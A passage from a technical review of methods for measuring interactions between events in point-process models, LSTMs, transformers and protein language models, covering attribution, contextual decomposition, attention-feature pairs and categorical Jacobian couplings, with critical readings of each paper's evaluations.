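| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Second difference in rate | Second difference in log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.92 |
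| Log-linear | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

In the log-linear model, A multiplies the rate by 4 and B multiplies it by 5, so together they multiply it by 20. As with log-odds and probability, whether the events interact depends on the scale. The rate is the natural scale for working out how many more events to expect, because adding up the rate over a period gives the expected count.

A Hawkes model's kernels can't be negative, so it can't represent maintenance that prevents breakdowns. It also can't represent an adverse reaction between two drugs that are harmless separately.

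### Recovering influence from a neural network

Neural point processes replace the sum of kernels with a network that takes the whole history as input. This lets past events interact freely, but the fitted model no longer contains a kernel to plot. *CAUSE* (Zhang, Panum and colleagues, 2020) uses attribution to recover a substitute for the kernel. Its aim is to find Granger causality, which holds when past events of one type improve predictions of another type beyond what the rest of the history provides.

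CAUSE first trains a recurrent network to predict the intensity of every event type. The output to explain is the intensity accumulated between one event and the next, which is an expected count. Integrated Gradients divides this count among the past events. The baseline replaces each event's type with a vector of zeros and keeps its time. To score the influence of type k′ on type k, CAUSE adds up the attributions of all k′ events over the dataset and divides by the number of k′ events:

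Y(k′ → k) = (sum of attributions of k′ events to predictions of k) / (number of k′ events).

Attributing every prediction separately would take far too long for millions of events. Because Integrated Gradients is linear, Zhang and colleagues add up the predictions in a batch of sequences and attribute them together. This is over a thousand times faster for long sequences in large batches.

Ordinary training never includes the all-zero baseline, so the network's output there could be arbitrary. CAUSE therefore adds a penalty that pushes this output towards zero. With the baseline output near zero, the attributions must add up to nearly the whole expected count, even if past events have no effect and type k occurs only at its spontaneous rate, so some of that rate can appear as influence. This matters less for ranking the sources of one event type than for comparing scores between types with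 very different base rates.

Zhang and colleagues tested CAUSE on three synthetic datasets with known influences and on MemeTracker, which records how phrases spread between websites. For MemeTracker, they used links between sites as a rough substitute for the true influences. The scores below are AUCs, where an AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true influence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

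| Dataset | How past events combine | Best Hawkes method | CAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | Effects add up in the rate | 0.997 | 0.920 |
| Inhibition | Effects add up in the log rate | 0.546 | 0.921 |
| Synergy | A and B have a large joint effect on E | 0.876 | 0.991 |
| MemeTracker | Unknown | 0.539 | 0.623 |

CAUSE clearly copes with a wider range of processes than the Hawkes methods, although the methods it beats on MemeTracker are weak. A high score on the Synergy dataset does not show that a method has detected the interaction between A and B. In that dataset, A and B greatly raise the rate of E only when both have occurred recently, while C raises it independently. The answer key lists only which types influence E, so it would be the same if A and B acted separately. The Hawkes methods scored 0.87 even though they cannot represent the joint effect.

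CAUSE therefore measures only influence. It can hide an interaction, because a source's effects may average to zero if it raises the rate in some contexts and lowers it in others. But its network predicted the synthetic data almost as well as the true process did, so the network had probably learned the joint effect. An analyst could test for this effect by zeroing A alone, B alone, and then both in the same network, and taking the second difference of the expected counts.

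Other methods learn influence during training instead of computing it afterwards. Shou, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Attention-to-Influence Neural Models for Event Sequences*, work with sequences that record the order of events but not their times. Their model starts with a prior probability that each event type influences each other type, and updates it using the network's attention. It then samples from the updated probabilities and focuses on the sampled types when it predicts the next event. Shou and colleagues report that it identifies influencing types better than existing methods. Even if attention is a sound basis for this, the result is only a set of influencing types for each target. Two types belong in the set whether they act separately or only together, so the set doesn't show whether they interact.

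*Interpretable Neural Temporal Point Processes For Modelling Electronic Health Records* (Liu, 2024) introduced Inf2vec, which gives every event type a separate embedding for each type it might influence. A hypertension diagnosis would have one vector for its effect on strokes and another for its effect on check-ups. If two types have similar vectors for the same target, they should affect that target similarly. The idea comes from the Hawkes process, where a kernel's strength and speed of decay form a vector of two numbers.

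Liu simulated three Hawkes datasets with five or nine event types, reduced both the learned vectors and the true kernel parameters to one number each, and compared the two sets of numbers as coloured grids. The grids look alike, but Liu gives no score for the agreement. We also can't tell from similar vectors whether the shared effect is strong or weak, or whether it raises or lowers the rate. Inf2vec measures only influence. Any interactions arise later, in the recurrent network that combines the vectors, and the rate in Hawkes data contains no interactions for that network to learn.

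### Neural models that keep the sum

Another approach is to build a flexible model that still adds up one term per past event. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Neural Marked Point Processes for Interpretable Event Interaction Modeling*, use

λₖ(t) = σ(αₖ + Σ fₖᵢ→ₖ(t − tᵢ)),

where αₖ sets the spontaneous rate and σ is a link function that keeps the rate positive. The kernel f can be negative, which allows inhibition. It is the product of a signed strength and a curve between 0 and 1 that peaks after a learned delay.

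Although the title refers to event interaction, each kernel measures the influence of one event type on another. Two past events can affect each other's contributions only through the nonlinearity of σ. For their real datasets, Xu and colleagues use a link that equals e^z when the sum z is negative and z + 1 otherwise. Suppose A and B each add 1.5 to the sum. Starting from z = −3, the rates are 0.05 with neither event, 0.22 with either one and 1 with both, so the second difference is 0.60. Starting from z = 1, the rates are 2, 3.5 and 5, so the second difference is 0. The effects of events therefore multiply when the rate is below 1 and add when it is above 1. Changing the unit of time from days to weeks would move that boundary, so such an interaction is hard to interpret as a finding about A and B.

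To check the kernels, the synthetic tests use one process in which events of type E1 raise the rate of E2 after a delay of 1.0, and another in which they lower it after the same delay. After training on 6,000 sequences from each, the model estimated the delays as 0.992 and 0.997. It also correctly found almost no influence between the other pairs of types.

The inhibitory process contains a large interaction that these tests don't examine. E2 normally occurs at a rate of 1.0. One E1 event at its peak effect reduces this to 0.0007, and a second E1 event at nearly the same moment has almost nothing left to suppress, so the second difference is about +1.0, which is pure redundancy. The fitted model should reproduce this, but only because Xu and colleagues gave it the same link function that generated the data. The correct link function is unknown for real data.

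A simulated warehouse is a harder test, because its events follow stock-keeping rules instead of a point process. Customer orders reduce the stock, low stock triggers a replenishment order, and new stock arrives after an average of about 4.0 time units. If stock runs out, customer orders stop until the delivery. The model estimated the delivery delay as 3.92 and got the direction of all four published kernels right.

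Two of the warehouse's rules are interactions. The stock starts at 10 and the warehouse reorders at 5, so the first four orders trigger nothing and the fifth triggers a replenishment. The fitted kernel represents this threshold as a general tendency for orders to make replenishment more likely. The other rule is that deliveries affect customer orders only after a stockout. If customers normally place 2.5 orders per time unit, the rate is 0 after a stockout alone, but 2.5 after a delivery alone or a stockout followed by a delivery. The second difference is therefore +2.5. A sum of kernels can imitate this if the stockout's effect fades at about the right time, or if the delivery adds enough to cancel it, but such a delivery kernel would also raise orders when there had been no stockout. Xu and colleagues show one sequence in which the predicted rate recovers on delivery, which doesn't establish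 how the model produces the recovery.

### Removing an event from the sum

*Hyper Hawkes Processes* (Boyd, Warrington and colleagues, 2025) also adds up one term per past event, but lets the rest of the history change how each term develops. Every event creates a particle, a vector that carries the event's effect forward in time. After each new event, a recurrent network called a hypernetwork sets how all existing particles grow, fade or rotate. The model adds up the particles and applies a link function to get the rates.

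To measure an event's influence, Boyd and colleagues borrow from regression diagnostics, which compare a fitted line with and without one observation. This is a close relative of the statistical influence function, with the weight going all the way from 1 to 0. They remove particle i from the sum and record the change in the rate:

DFλ(i) = λ − (the rate without particle i).

Adding up DFλ(i) over time gives the number of later events that, according to the model, event i encouraged or prevented. The same formula works for a group of particles.

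A group's score still includes the separate effects of its members. A pair interaction requires one more step, since the second difference with all other particles in place is

Δ(i, j) = DFλ(i) + DFλ(j) − DFλ(i and j).

For example, suppose the link is log(1 + e^z), the starting sum is −2, and two particles add 1.5 and 2. Their single-event scores are 1.01 and 1.23, respectively, and removing both lowers the rate by 1.57. The second difference is 0.66. Because this link curves upwards everywhere, the second difference is always positive for two particles that push in the same direction and always negative for two that push in opposite directions. Its sign can therefore be determined from the two single-event scores.

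Removing a particle doesn't change the interactions that the model learns from data, because those are in the hypernetwork. This can matter a lot, as in the synthetic memory task that Boyd and colleagues use. Blue and orange events arrive at random until a green event occurs, and then the colour that came just before green repeats after a fixed delay. To predict the right colour, a model must use both the green event, which determines when the repeat happens, and the event before it, which determines the colour.

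The trained model predicted the right colour at the right time, but the leave-one-out scores gave nearly all the influence to green events and almost none to the blue or orange event before them. Boyd and colleagues attribute the choice of colour to the green particle and the hypernetwork together. The hypernetwork had already processed the earlier event and used it to steer the green particle, so deleting the earlier event's own particle changed little. The earlier event's near-zero score therefore does not mean that it was irrelevant, because the rule depends on both events.

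The remedy is to remove the event from the history before the hypernetwork reads it, then rerun the whole model. Four such runs give a proper second difference for any pair. The published scores measure the influence of events or groups through their particles, and Boyd and colleagues describe them as an incomplete account of the model's calculation. In one example, the model also used an earlier green event to produce a later repeat, although only the latest green event mattered in the task.

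### Whether real data need interactions

Comparing the full Hyper Hawkes model with a version that lacks the hypernetwork gives a rough test of whether past events modify each other's effects in real data. Without the hypernetwork, the particles develop independently, so only the link function can make them interact. Across seven datasets, including online purchases, taxi trips and hospital records, the full model always gave the observed events a higher likelihood. It gave each event about 1.7 times the probability density on average on the music-listening dataset Last.fm, and about 2.3 times on the medical dataset MIMIC-II. The hypernetwork also adds parameters, which could account for some of the gain.

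Xu and colleagues' model has no hypernetwork, yet it predicted the time of the next event more accurately than eight competitors on all five of their real datasets. This seems to support the opposite view, but timing error is not very sensitive to interactions. Removing the hypernetwork from the Hyper Hawkes model changed the same kind of error by only about 1% or less on six of the seven datasets.

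The competitors' errors also differ between the two papers. On taxi trips, the Neural Hawkes Process, a recurrent model, has a timing error of 0.369 in the comparison by Xu and colleagues but 0.282 in the one by Boyd and colleagues. The structured model's error is 0.298, which lies between the two. The same pattern holds for Amazon reviews and Stack Overflow badges. Unless the two groups prepared the data differently, much of the structured model's lead may come from how each group turned intensities into predicted times. The likelihood comparison is the better evidence, and it favours letting past events interact.

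## Interactions read from recurrent states and attention

We can use the particles in a Hyper Hawkes model to explain a prediction without masking inputs, but an event can also act through a part of the network that the particles don't cover. Recurrent networks and transformers contain similar internal quantities. Both combine events partly by multiplying one sum by another, and we can expand such a product into a separate term for each pair of components.

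### Contextual decomposition

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one event at a time and carries a memory c forward. At step t it updates the memory and computes an output h:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

Here g is new material, and f, i and o are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new material to add and how much memory to output, respectively. The gates and g all depend on both the current event and the previous output, so multiplying a gate by g combines information from different events.

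Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, use these products to separate a chosen phrase from the rest of a text. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits each output into hₜ = βₜ + γₜ. The part β comes from the phrase, and γ contains everything else, including the joint effects of the phrase and its context. At each step, the method does the following:

1. Write f, i and g as sums of contributions from the current word, the two parts of the previous output, and a constant.
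2. Multiply out the products in the memory update.
3. Add the terms that involve only the phrase to β and the others to γ.

After the last word, the classifier's final weights convert β into a score for the phrase.

Suppose the phrase contributes 0.1 to a gate and the context 0.6, while the phrase contributes 2 to the new material and the context −1. The product, 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, expands into 0.2 from the phrase alone, −0.6 from the context alone and 1.1 from the two together. β is assigned the 0.2, and γ is assigned the other two terms, which sum to 0.5.

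The first step needs an approximation because the gates are curved functions of their inputs. Murdoch and colleagues average each contribution over all the orders in which the contributions could arrive, as in a Shapley value. For two contributions inside a tanh, the share of the first is

L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)].

If y₁ comes from the phrase and y₂ from the context, the phrase's share depends on both. The context also affects β through the output gate o, which Murdoch and colleagues do not split because doing so did not improve their results. The phrase's score is therefore not what the network would compute from the phrase alone.

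To measure an interaction, they subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

interaction = score("not bad") − score("not") − score("bad").

The joint terms between "not" and "bad" go to γ when the phrase is just "not" and to β when it is "not bad", so the subtraction recovers them. The formula resembles a second difference in the empty context, but the network processes the full sentence for all three scores.

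Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM that classified film reviews with 87.2% accuracy. The reviews came from a dataset with human sentiment labels for individual phrases. The method's interaction scores clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", from those that make it negative, such as "isn't very interesting". The two groups overlapped more when scores were computed by replacing words with zeros.

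Another test used long phrases whose sentiment opposed that of the whole review. On a scale where 1 means the scores of positive and negative phrases are completely separate, contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and the best alternative 0.61. The test for single words was how well their scores correlated with the coefficients of a simpler classifier. Contextual decomposition had a correlation of 0.76 on the film reviews, just above Integrated Gradients at 0.72, but an older method did slightly better on Yelp reviews.

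These tests compare the scores with human labels or another model, not with how the LSTM responds when a word changes. If the LSTM handles a negation incorrectly, a faithful interaction score should have the wrong sign, and the negation test would count that as a failure of the method.

The original method scores only contiguous phrases, so it can't isolate "not" and "good" in "not especially good". The equations don't require this restriction, since they depend only on whether the current word belongs to the chosen group. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore describes the split for sets of words. It also warns that the method can divide credit wrongly between the chosen words and their interactions with the context. To measure how much words depend on each other, it uses the nonlinearity that remains after the split.

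Later versions changed other parts of the method. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2019) extended the method to convolutional networks and used it to build a hierarchy of phrases. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) let the analyst choose which joint terms to include in β. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin and colleagues, 2020) averaged a phrase's score over sampled replacements for the surrounding words, which makes the score depend less on one context.

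### The pairwise form of an attention score

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the sequence, known as the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is therefore a sum of the event's embedding and the outputs of earlier components. Attention heads then move information between positions. To decide how much position q should take from position k, a head computes a score from their vectors:

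score(q, k) = x_q M x_kᵀ,

where M is a learned matrix. The vector x_q is the query side and x_k the key side. If x_q is a sum of components aᵢ and x_k a sum of components bⱼ, then

score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ M bⱼᵀ.

Each term involves one component from each side, and the terms add up to the score exactly. (If the model rescales its vectors before this step, the analyst has to hold the rescaling factor fixed. Some models also change M with the distance between the positions.)

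Every term is also a second difference. If we remove aᵢ alone from the query, bⱼ alone from the key, and then both together, keeping all other components fixed, the second difference in the score is aᵢMbⱼᵀ, whatever those other components are. Two components of the query, or two of the key, have a second difference of zero. The choice of context, which complicates most interaction measures, therefore does not affect the second differences of the attention score.

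The attention weights lack that simplicity because the head computes them with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total so that the weights for a query add up to 1. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a large term in one position's score has no effect if every other position's score contains an equal term.

The head then multiplies each position's value, a vector computed from that position's residual stream, by the position's weight and adds up the results. Suppose the last position always gives event A a weight of 0.9, and A's value contributes 1 to the output before weighting, while the other values contribute nothing. The weight is large, but A adds 0.9 to the output whatever the last event is, so the second difference between A and the last event is zero.

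Two events can also interact without any attention between them. Suppose the last position attends to A, B and a neutral event. A and B each have an exponentiated score of 10 and a value of 1 when present, and a score of 1 and a value of 0 when replaced. The neutral event always has a score of 1 and a value of 0. The output is 10/12 = 0.83 with either A or B alone, 20/21 = 0.95 with both and 0 with neither. The second difference is −0.71, entirely because the attention weights must sum to 1, so adding either event reduces the weight on the other.

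Attention weights are also harder to attribute to specific events after the first layer, because each position's vector can then include information from many others. A large weight between positions 3 and 9 in a later layer may therefore not concern events 3 and 9. Averaging weights over many patients, as some work on health records does, doesn't solve this. Attention heads in some protein models match physical contacts between amino acids, but a contact is a coupling between two positions, not an interaction in how they affect a separate output.

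### Attention attribution

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, account for how the model uses its attention weights. They treat the weights as inputs and apply Integrated Gradients to them. For head h in a layer with attention matrices A,

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα,

where F is the model's output and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The integral starts with no attention at all and increases the weights to their actual values. Hao and colleagues approximate it with 20 steps and add up the results over the heads in a layer. Adding them up over layers as well gives one score for each pair of positions.

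In one example, the language model BERT classified two sentences as contradictory. The largest attention weights in one head involved the marker that separates the sentences, but these connections had little attribution. The largest attributions were between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second.

The score still measures how much an attention connection contributes, not a second difference between events. If the output is a sum of values with fixed attention weights, the score for the connection to event j is its attention weight times the value of event j. This score is usually non-zero even though no two events interact. The path also passes through states that never occur in the model, because real attention weights add up to 1 and the scaled weights add up to α.

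Hao and colleagues checked the scores by removing attention heads from BERT. With only 10% of the heads left, its accuracy on a sentence-comparison task was about 60% when they chose the heads by attribution and about 40% when they used an earlier gradient-based method. This supports using the scores to measure which heads matter, but it doesn't test the scores for pairs of words.

A second test, which inserted the highest-scoring word patterns into other inputs, comes closer to doing so. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence reduced BERT's accuracy on cases of entailment from 82.87% to 0.80%, but the reported results don't compare this drop with the effects of adding each word alone. One pattern that misled BERT on positive film reviews contained the word "nowhere", which could have lowered the rating on its own.

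Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, object to scaling every layer's attention at once. Attention in later layers depends on the output of earlier ones, so forcing all the weights together can distort the gradients. Their method scales the attention in one layer and lets the model recompute the layers after it. It did better in most of their question-answering comparisons.

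### Interactions between regulatory DNA features

Genomics researchers have used attention more directly as an interaction score. *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features* (Ullah and Ben-Hur, 2021) introduced SATORI, a network that detects DNA motifs with convolutional filters and then applies self-attention. To find interacting motifs, Ullah and Ben-Hur take the largest attention weight across the heads for each pair of positions and assign it to the filters active at those positions. They then test whether a pair of filters has higher weights than it does in background sequences, and match the filters to proteins with known motifs.

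Ullah and Ben-Hur first tested SATORI on a simulation like the one Greenside and colleagues used for Deep Feature Interaction Maps, with ELF1 and SIX5 as the only interacting pair. All of SATORI's significant interactions involved these two proteins. On human promoters, the regions where genes start, SATORI found 123 pairs. One database of known interactions contained 4 of them, and another 9. They report that both overlaps were well above chance, but the databases are far too small to show how many of the other pairs are real.

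They also found that SATORI's promoter pairs included 14 of the top 15 pairs from the scoring method behind Deep Feature Interaction Maps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 14 pairs could appear anywhere in SATORI's list, and both methods explained the same trained network, so both could reflect a mistake the network had learned.

In *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026) used a harder test with known answers. They created datasets with 40, 60 or 80 interacting pairs among 20, 25 or 30 proteins, respectively. Each dataset had 60,000 sequences of 300 nucleotides. A positive sequence contained three interacting pairs, with the two motifs in a pair 8 to 15 nucleotides apart. A negative sequence contained one to three motifs from the same set, at least 40 nucleotides apart.

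The paper measures SATORI's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs that the method finds. A perfect score is 1. On the dataset with 60 pairs, the basic network scored 0.33, or 0.36 with an added recurrent layer. Someone who knew the 25 proteins and listed all 300 possible pairs would also score 0.33, because the list would include every true pair but only 20% of it would be correct. SATORI's task is harder because it must first learn the motifs and identify the proteins. Even so, the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that attention layers discover regulatory interactions "effectively and accurately".

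The simulation may be part of the problem. Positive sequences have six implanted motifs and negative ones have at most three, so a network could classify many of them by counting motifs, without learning which ones belong together. The answer key lists the pairs that the researchers implanted, which the network doesn't necessarily use. This might also explain why the recurrent layer raised classification AUC from 0.88 to 0.96 but barely changed the F1 score.

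The attention maps support the same conclusion. They contain vertical lines at the motifs, which means that positions throughout the sequence attend to the motifs. Such a line shows that a motif matters but not what it interacts with.

Jabeen and Ben-Hur also compared ways of scoring the pairs. Raw attention and attention attribution gave similar results in SATORI, unlike in BERT, perhaps because SATORI has one attention layer close to its motif detectors, while BERT has twelve in succession. Both methods did better than Deep Feature Interaction Maps when training included a penalty for spreading attention over many positions. With a deeper network, raw attention was also over 100 times faster than Deep Feature Interaction Maps. Adding layers after the attention layer improved the network's predictions but made the reported interactions slightly less accurate.

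### Pairs of learned features

An attention score splits into pairs for any choice of components, but some choices are much easier to interpret. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use features from sparse autoencoders. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant and an error term, then list the largest products between query-side and key-side features. To connect these products to a prediction, they also calculate how much each head contributes to one feature's effect on another in the next layer.

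One of the prompts for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Earlier work had shown that the model copied the name from its first appearance, but not why it attended there. The new method showed that attention heads at the last word attended to names in general, and especially to names of aunts and uncles.

In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary" and the model adds "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair contributed separately to the attention score. A "Mary" feature on the query side matched a "word after Mary" feature on the key side, and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little. A single score for the two positions would not show these separate contributions.

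Kamath and colleagues checked several explanations by changing features inside selected heads. When they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally" on the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", weakening the "opposite" feature made the model predict synonyms instead. These interventions test the model's behaviour directly, but they change only one side of a pair at a time. A second difference would show how much the pair matters to the final prediction.

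In the "Sally" example, the researchers had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate for the change. Softmax also complicates attribution, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the attention scores but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

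Related methods use the same pairwise structure. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into rules in which one feature followed later by another makes an output feature more or less likely. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional signals that explain why a head attends to a particular token.

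### A linear graph of the whole transformer

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) extends the decomposition to a transformer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The paper treats attention and MLPs as lookups that compare an input with a set of keys and add up the matching values. If we fix how strongly each value was selected during the prediction, the model becomes a graph of linear connections. The paper's algorithm, UNPACK, traces credit for the prediction back through this graph to the input tokens, using a single run of the model.

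The "interaction score" that Chen and colleagues give each connection measures how strongly one component feeds another, which this report calls influence. For an attention head, the score is the standard deviation, across positions, of the component's contribution to the head's attention scores. A contribution that is the same at every position correctly scores zero, since it does not change the softmax output.

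They checked these scores in five Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For a sample of components, they subtracted the component's output from what later attention layers or MLPs received and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in performance ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

The researchers also compared UNPACK's routes with a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", this circuit helps the model choose "Alice". Earlier researchers had found it by replacing activity on individual connections with activity from another prompt. Across 100 prompts, with first-layer components left out, UNPACK recovered the expected type of head in at least 95% of searches, with a median rank of 3 or better. It also showed that the heads that suppress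 the repeated name mainly affect the queries of the heads that copy a name, not their keys.

Chen and colleagues found that first-layer components got high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name. When they ran matched prompts with three different names, components in the known circuit got credit much less often, while credit for first-layer components hardly changed. They conclude that a large contribution doesn't show that the model needs a component, and that checking whether it does may require a comparison prompt, which isn't always available.

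In a third test, they erased input tokens in order of their credit. UNPACK distinguished important from unimportant tokens about as well as the best of the three other methods tested, but the test only checks scores for single tokens. Many events interact through changes in attention, and fixing the selections removes those changes. In the earlier example of A and B competing for attention, each would have a fixed weight of 10/21, and their contributions would add up. To recover the second difference of −0.71, an analyst would have to mask the events and let the model recompute its attention.

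## Couplings between positions in protein and DNA models

People who measure interactions in film reviews or medical records rarely know which pairs of events should interact, but for biological molecules some of these pairs are known. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and laboratory experiments show which positions touch in the folded chain. When a mutation changes one of two touching amino acids, the protein often keeps its shape only if the other changes too, so the two positions tend to vary together across related species. A model that learns to predict amino acids can learn this dependence, which is called a coupling.

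Most of the protein work uses ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in masked amino acids in natural sequences. It predicts the amino acids at positions in its own input, not a separate quantity such as a patient's risk of readmission. Changing position i and recording the change in the prediction at position j therefore measures the directed influence of i on j. On the log-odds scale, though, the same number can also be an interaction between the two positions.

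### From log-odds to a second difference

Suppose a model defines a single joint distribution p over complete sequences. Take two positions, i and j, and hold the rest of the sequence, R, fixed. When position i contains the letter a, the log-odds of b over b₀ at position j are

log p(b | a, R) − log p(b₀ | a, R) = log p(a, b, R) − log p(a, b₀, R),

because the two conditional probabilities have the same denominator. If position i contained a₀ before, changing it to a shifts these log-odds by

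log p(a, b, R) − log p(a, b₀, R) − log p(a₀, b, R) + log p(a₀, b₀, R).

This is the second difference of the log joint probability, with a₀ and b₀ as the baselines. Changing j and recording the log-odds at i gives the same four terms, so it no longer matters which position is changed.

For example, suppose two positions in an RNA molecule contain G and C with probability 0.50, A and U with probability 0.30, G and U with probability 0.15, and A and C with probability 0.05. The odds of C over U at the second position are 3.33 after G and 0.17 after A, a ratio of 20. In the other direction, the odds of G over A at the first position are 10 with C and 0.5 with U, also a ratio of 20. The natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, is the second difference. Plain probabilities don't have this symmetry. Changing the first position from A to G raises the probability of C at the second by 0.63, while changing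 the second from U to C raises the probability of G at the first by 0.58.

The output in this second difference is the log-probability of the whole sequence, so a coupling means that two letters tend to occur together in sequences to which the model assigns high probability. It does not measure their joint effect on other outcomes, such as how tightly a protein binds a drug.

The identity also requires all the predictions to come from one joint distribution, but masked training teaches the network to predict each position without requiring these predictions to be consistent. If the network gave an odds ratio of 20 in one direction and 5 in the other, no joint distribution could produce both. Averaging the two gives a single score but doesn't remove the contradiction. A masked model's couplings are therefore only approximate second differences, and a large gap between the two directions is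 a sign that the approximation is poor.

### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced the categorical Jacobian, which extracts couplings from a protein model without any training on known structures. For a protein with L positions, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sequence. At every position it outputs 20 logits, one per amino acid, which equal the log-probabilities plus a constant shared by all 20.
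2. Substitute each of the 20 amino acids at each position in turn, and run the model on every altered sequence.
3. Subtract the original logits from the new ones. J[i, a, j, b] is the change in the logit for amino acid b at position j when position i is set to a.
4. Centre the values by subtracting their averages over a and over b.
5. Symmetrise them by averaging J[i, a, j, b] with J[j, b, i, a].
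6. Take the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the pair's 400 values. This gives one score, cᵢⱼ, per pair.
7. Apply the average product correction, which subtracts (total of row i × total of column j) / (total of the whole table) from cᵢⱼ.

Centring connects the logits to the log-odds identity. Subtracting the average over b removes the unknown constant and compares b with the average amino acid at position j. Subtracting the average over a compares a with the average amino acid at position i. If the model has a consistent joint distribution, each centred value is a second difference averaged over all 400 pairs of baseline amino acids, with the rest of the sequence held fixed. Real amino acids serve as the baselines, so no mask token or zero vector is needed. The Frobenius norm then discards the signs, so the final score measures how strongly two positions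 depend on each other but not which combinations the model favours.

The last step corrects for positions that respond to almost everything. It subtracts an expected score, based on the two positions' averages, from each pair's raw score. Suppose the average score in the table is 2, and two positions have averages of 4 and 3. Their expected score is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so a raw score of 7 becomes 1. A pair with averages of 1 and 2 has an expected score of 1, so a raw score of 3 becomes 2 and ranks higher.

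The traditional way to find couplings is to fit a Potts model to an alignment, a table of related proteins with their corresponding positions lined up. A Potts model gives the log-probability of a sequence as a sum of terms for single positions and pairs of positions. The categorical Jacobian recovers the pair terms exactly. The Potts model's second differences are the same in every context, whereas ESM-2's couplings can change with the rest of the sequence.

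Zhang and colleagues found that the method needs full substitutions. Changing the numbers that encode an amino acid only slightly, as a derivative does, gave less accurate contact maps than larger changes did. This fits a general problem with derivatives at the actual input, which can fail to reflect the effect of replacing an event.

Each run gives predictions for every position at once, so a protein with 300 positions needs only 5,700 single substitutions instead of about 16 million double ones.

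### How well the couplings match protein contacts

Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 on 1,431 proteins with known structures. For each protein, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs among positions more than 24 apart in the chain and measured the fraction that were true contacts. The categorical Jacobian averaged 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a linear model fitted to alignments. A contact predictor that other researchers had trained on known structures, with ESM-2's attention as input, scored 0.87.

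This is good evidence that the couplings reflect something real, but it doesn't show that ESM-2 has learned how proteins fold. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 natural protein variants that lack part of a structured region. ESMFold, the structure predictor built on ESM-2, generally gave the remaining part the shape it has in the complete protein, even where this exposed water-repelling patches that the missing part normally covers. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, did the same. There are no experimental structures for these variants, but the predicted shapes are physically unlikely.

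Zhang and colleagues conclude from a masking experiment that ESM-2 predicts contacts by detecting short motifs and using stored information about which ones go together, although they can't rule out that it also detects whole folds. They masked all of a protein's sequence except two 11-position segments that touch each other, then gradually revealed the positions beside them. For segments more than 100 positions apart, revealing 30 positions on the outer side of each segment restored the predicted contacts in half the pairs. Revealing positions at random was about 2.5 times less effective. In one starch-binding protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 neighbouring positions visible on each side and fully present with 14.

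### Contacts from a few attention heads

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) found that a single run of ESM-2 can replace the thousands that the categorical Jacobian needs. The method ranks the model's attention heads by how well each predicts contacts in ten proteins with known structures. For a new protein, it symmetrises the attention maps of the ten best heads, applies the average product correction and averages the results.

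Thorstenson used 29 proteins whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data and which had no close match in a large sequence database, to avoid proteins the model might have memorised. On the 650-million-parameter version, the ten heads scored 0.459 and the categorical Jacobian scored 0.369. The best single head scored 0.396, which is not significantly different from the Jacobian's score. Reading the heads was about 150 to 1,600 times faster than computing the Jacobian, depending on model size.

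With the same model, the Jacobian had scored higher, at 0.733, on 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Up to 36 percentage points of that accuracy may therefore depend on the proteins being related to the training data, though the newer proteins may also be harder, and the two tests used different atoms to measure the distance between amino acids.

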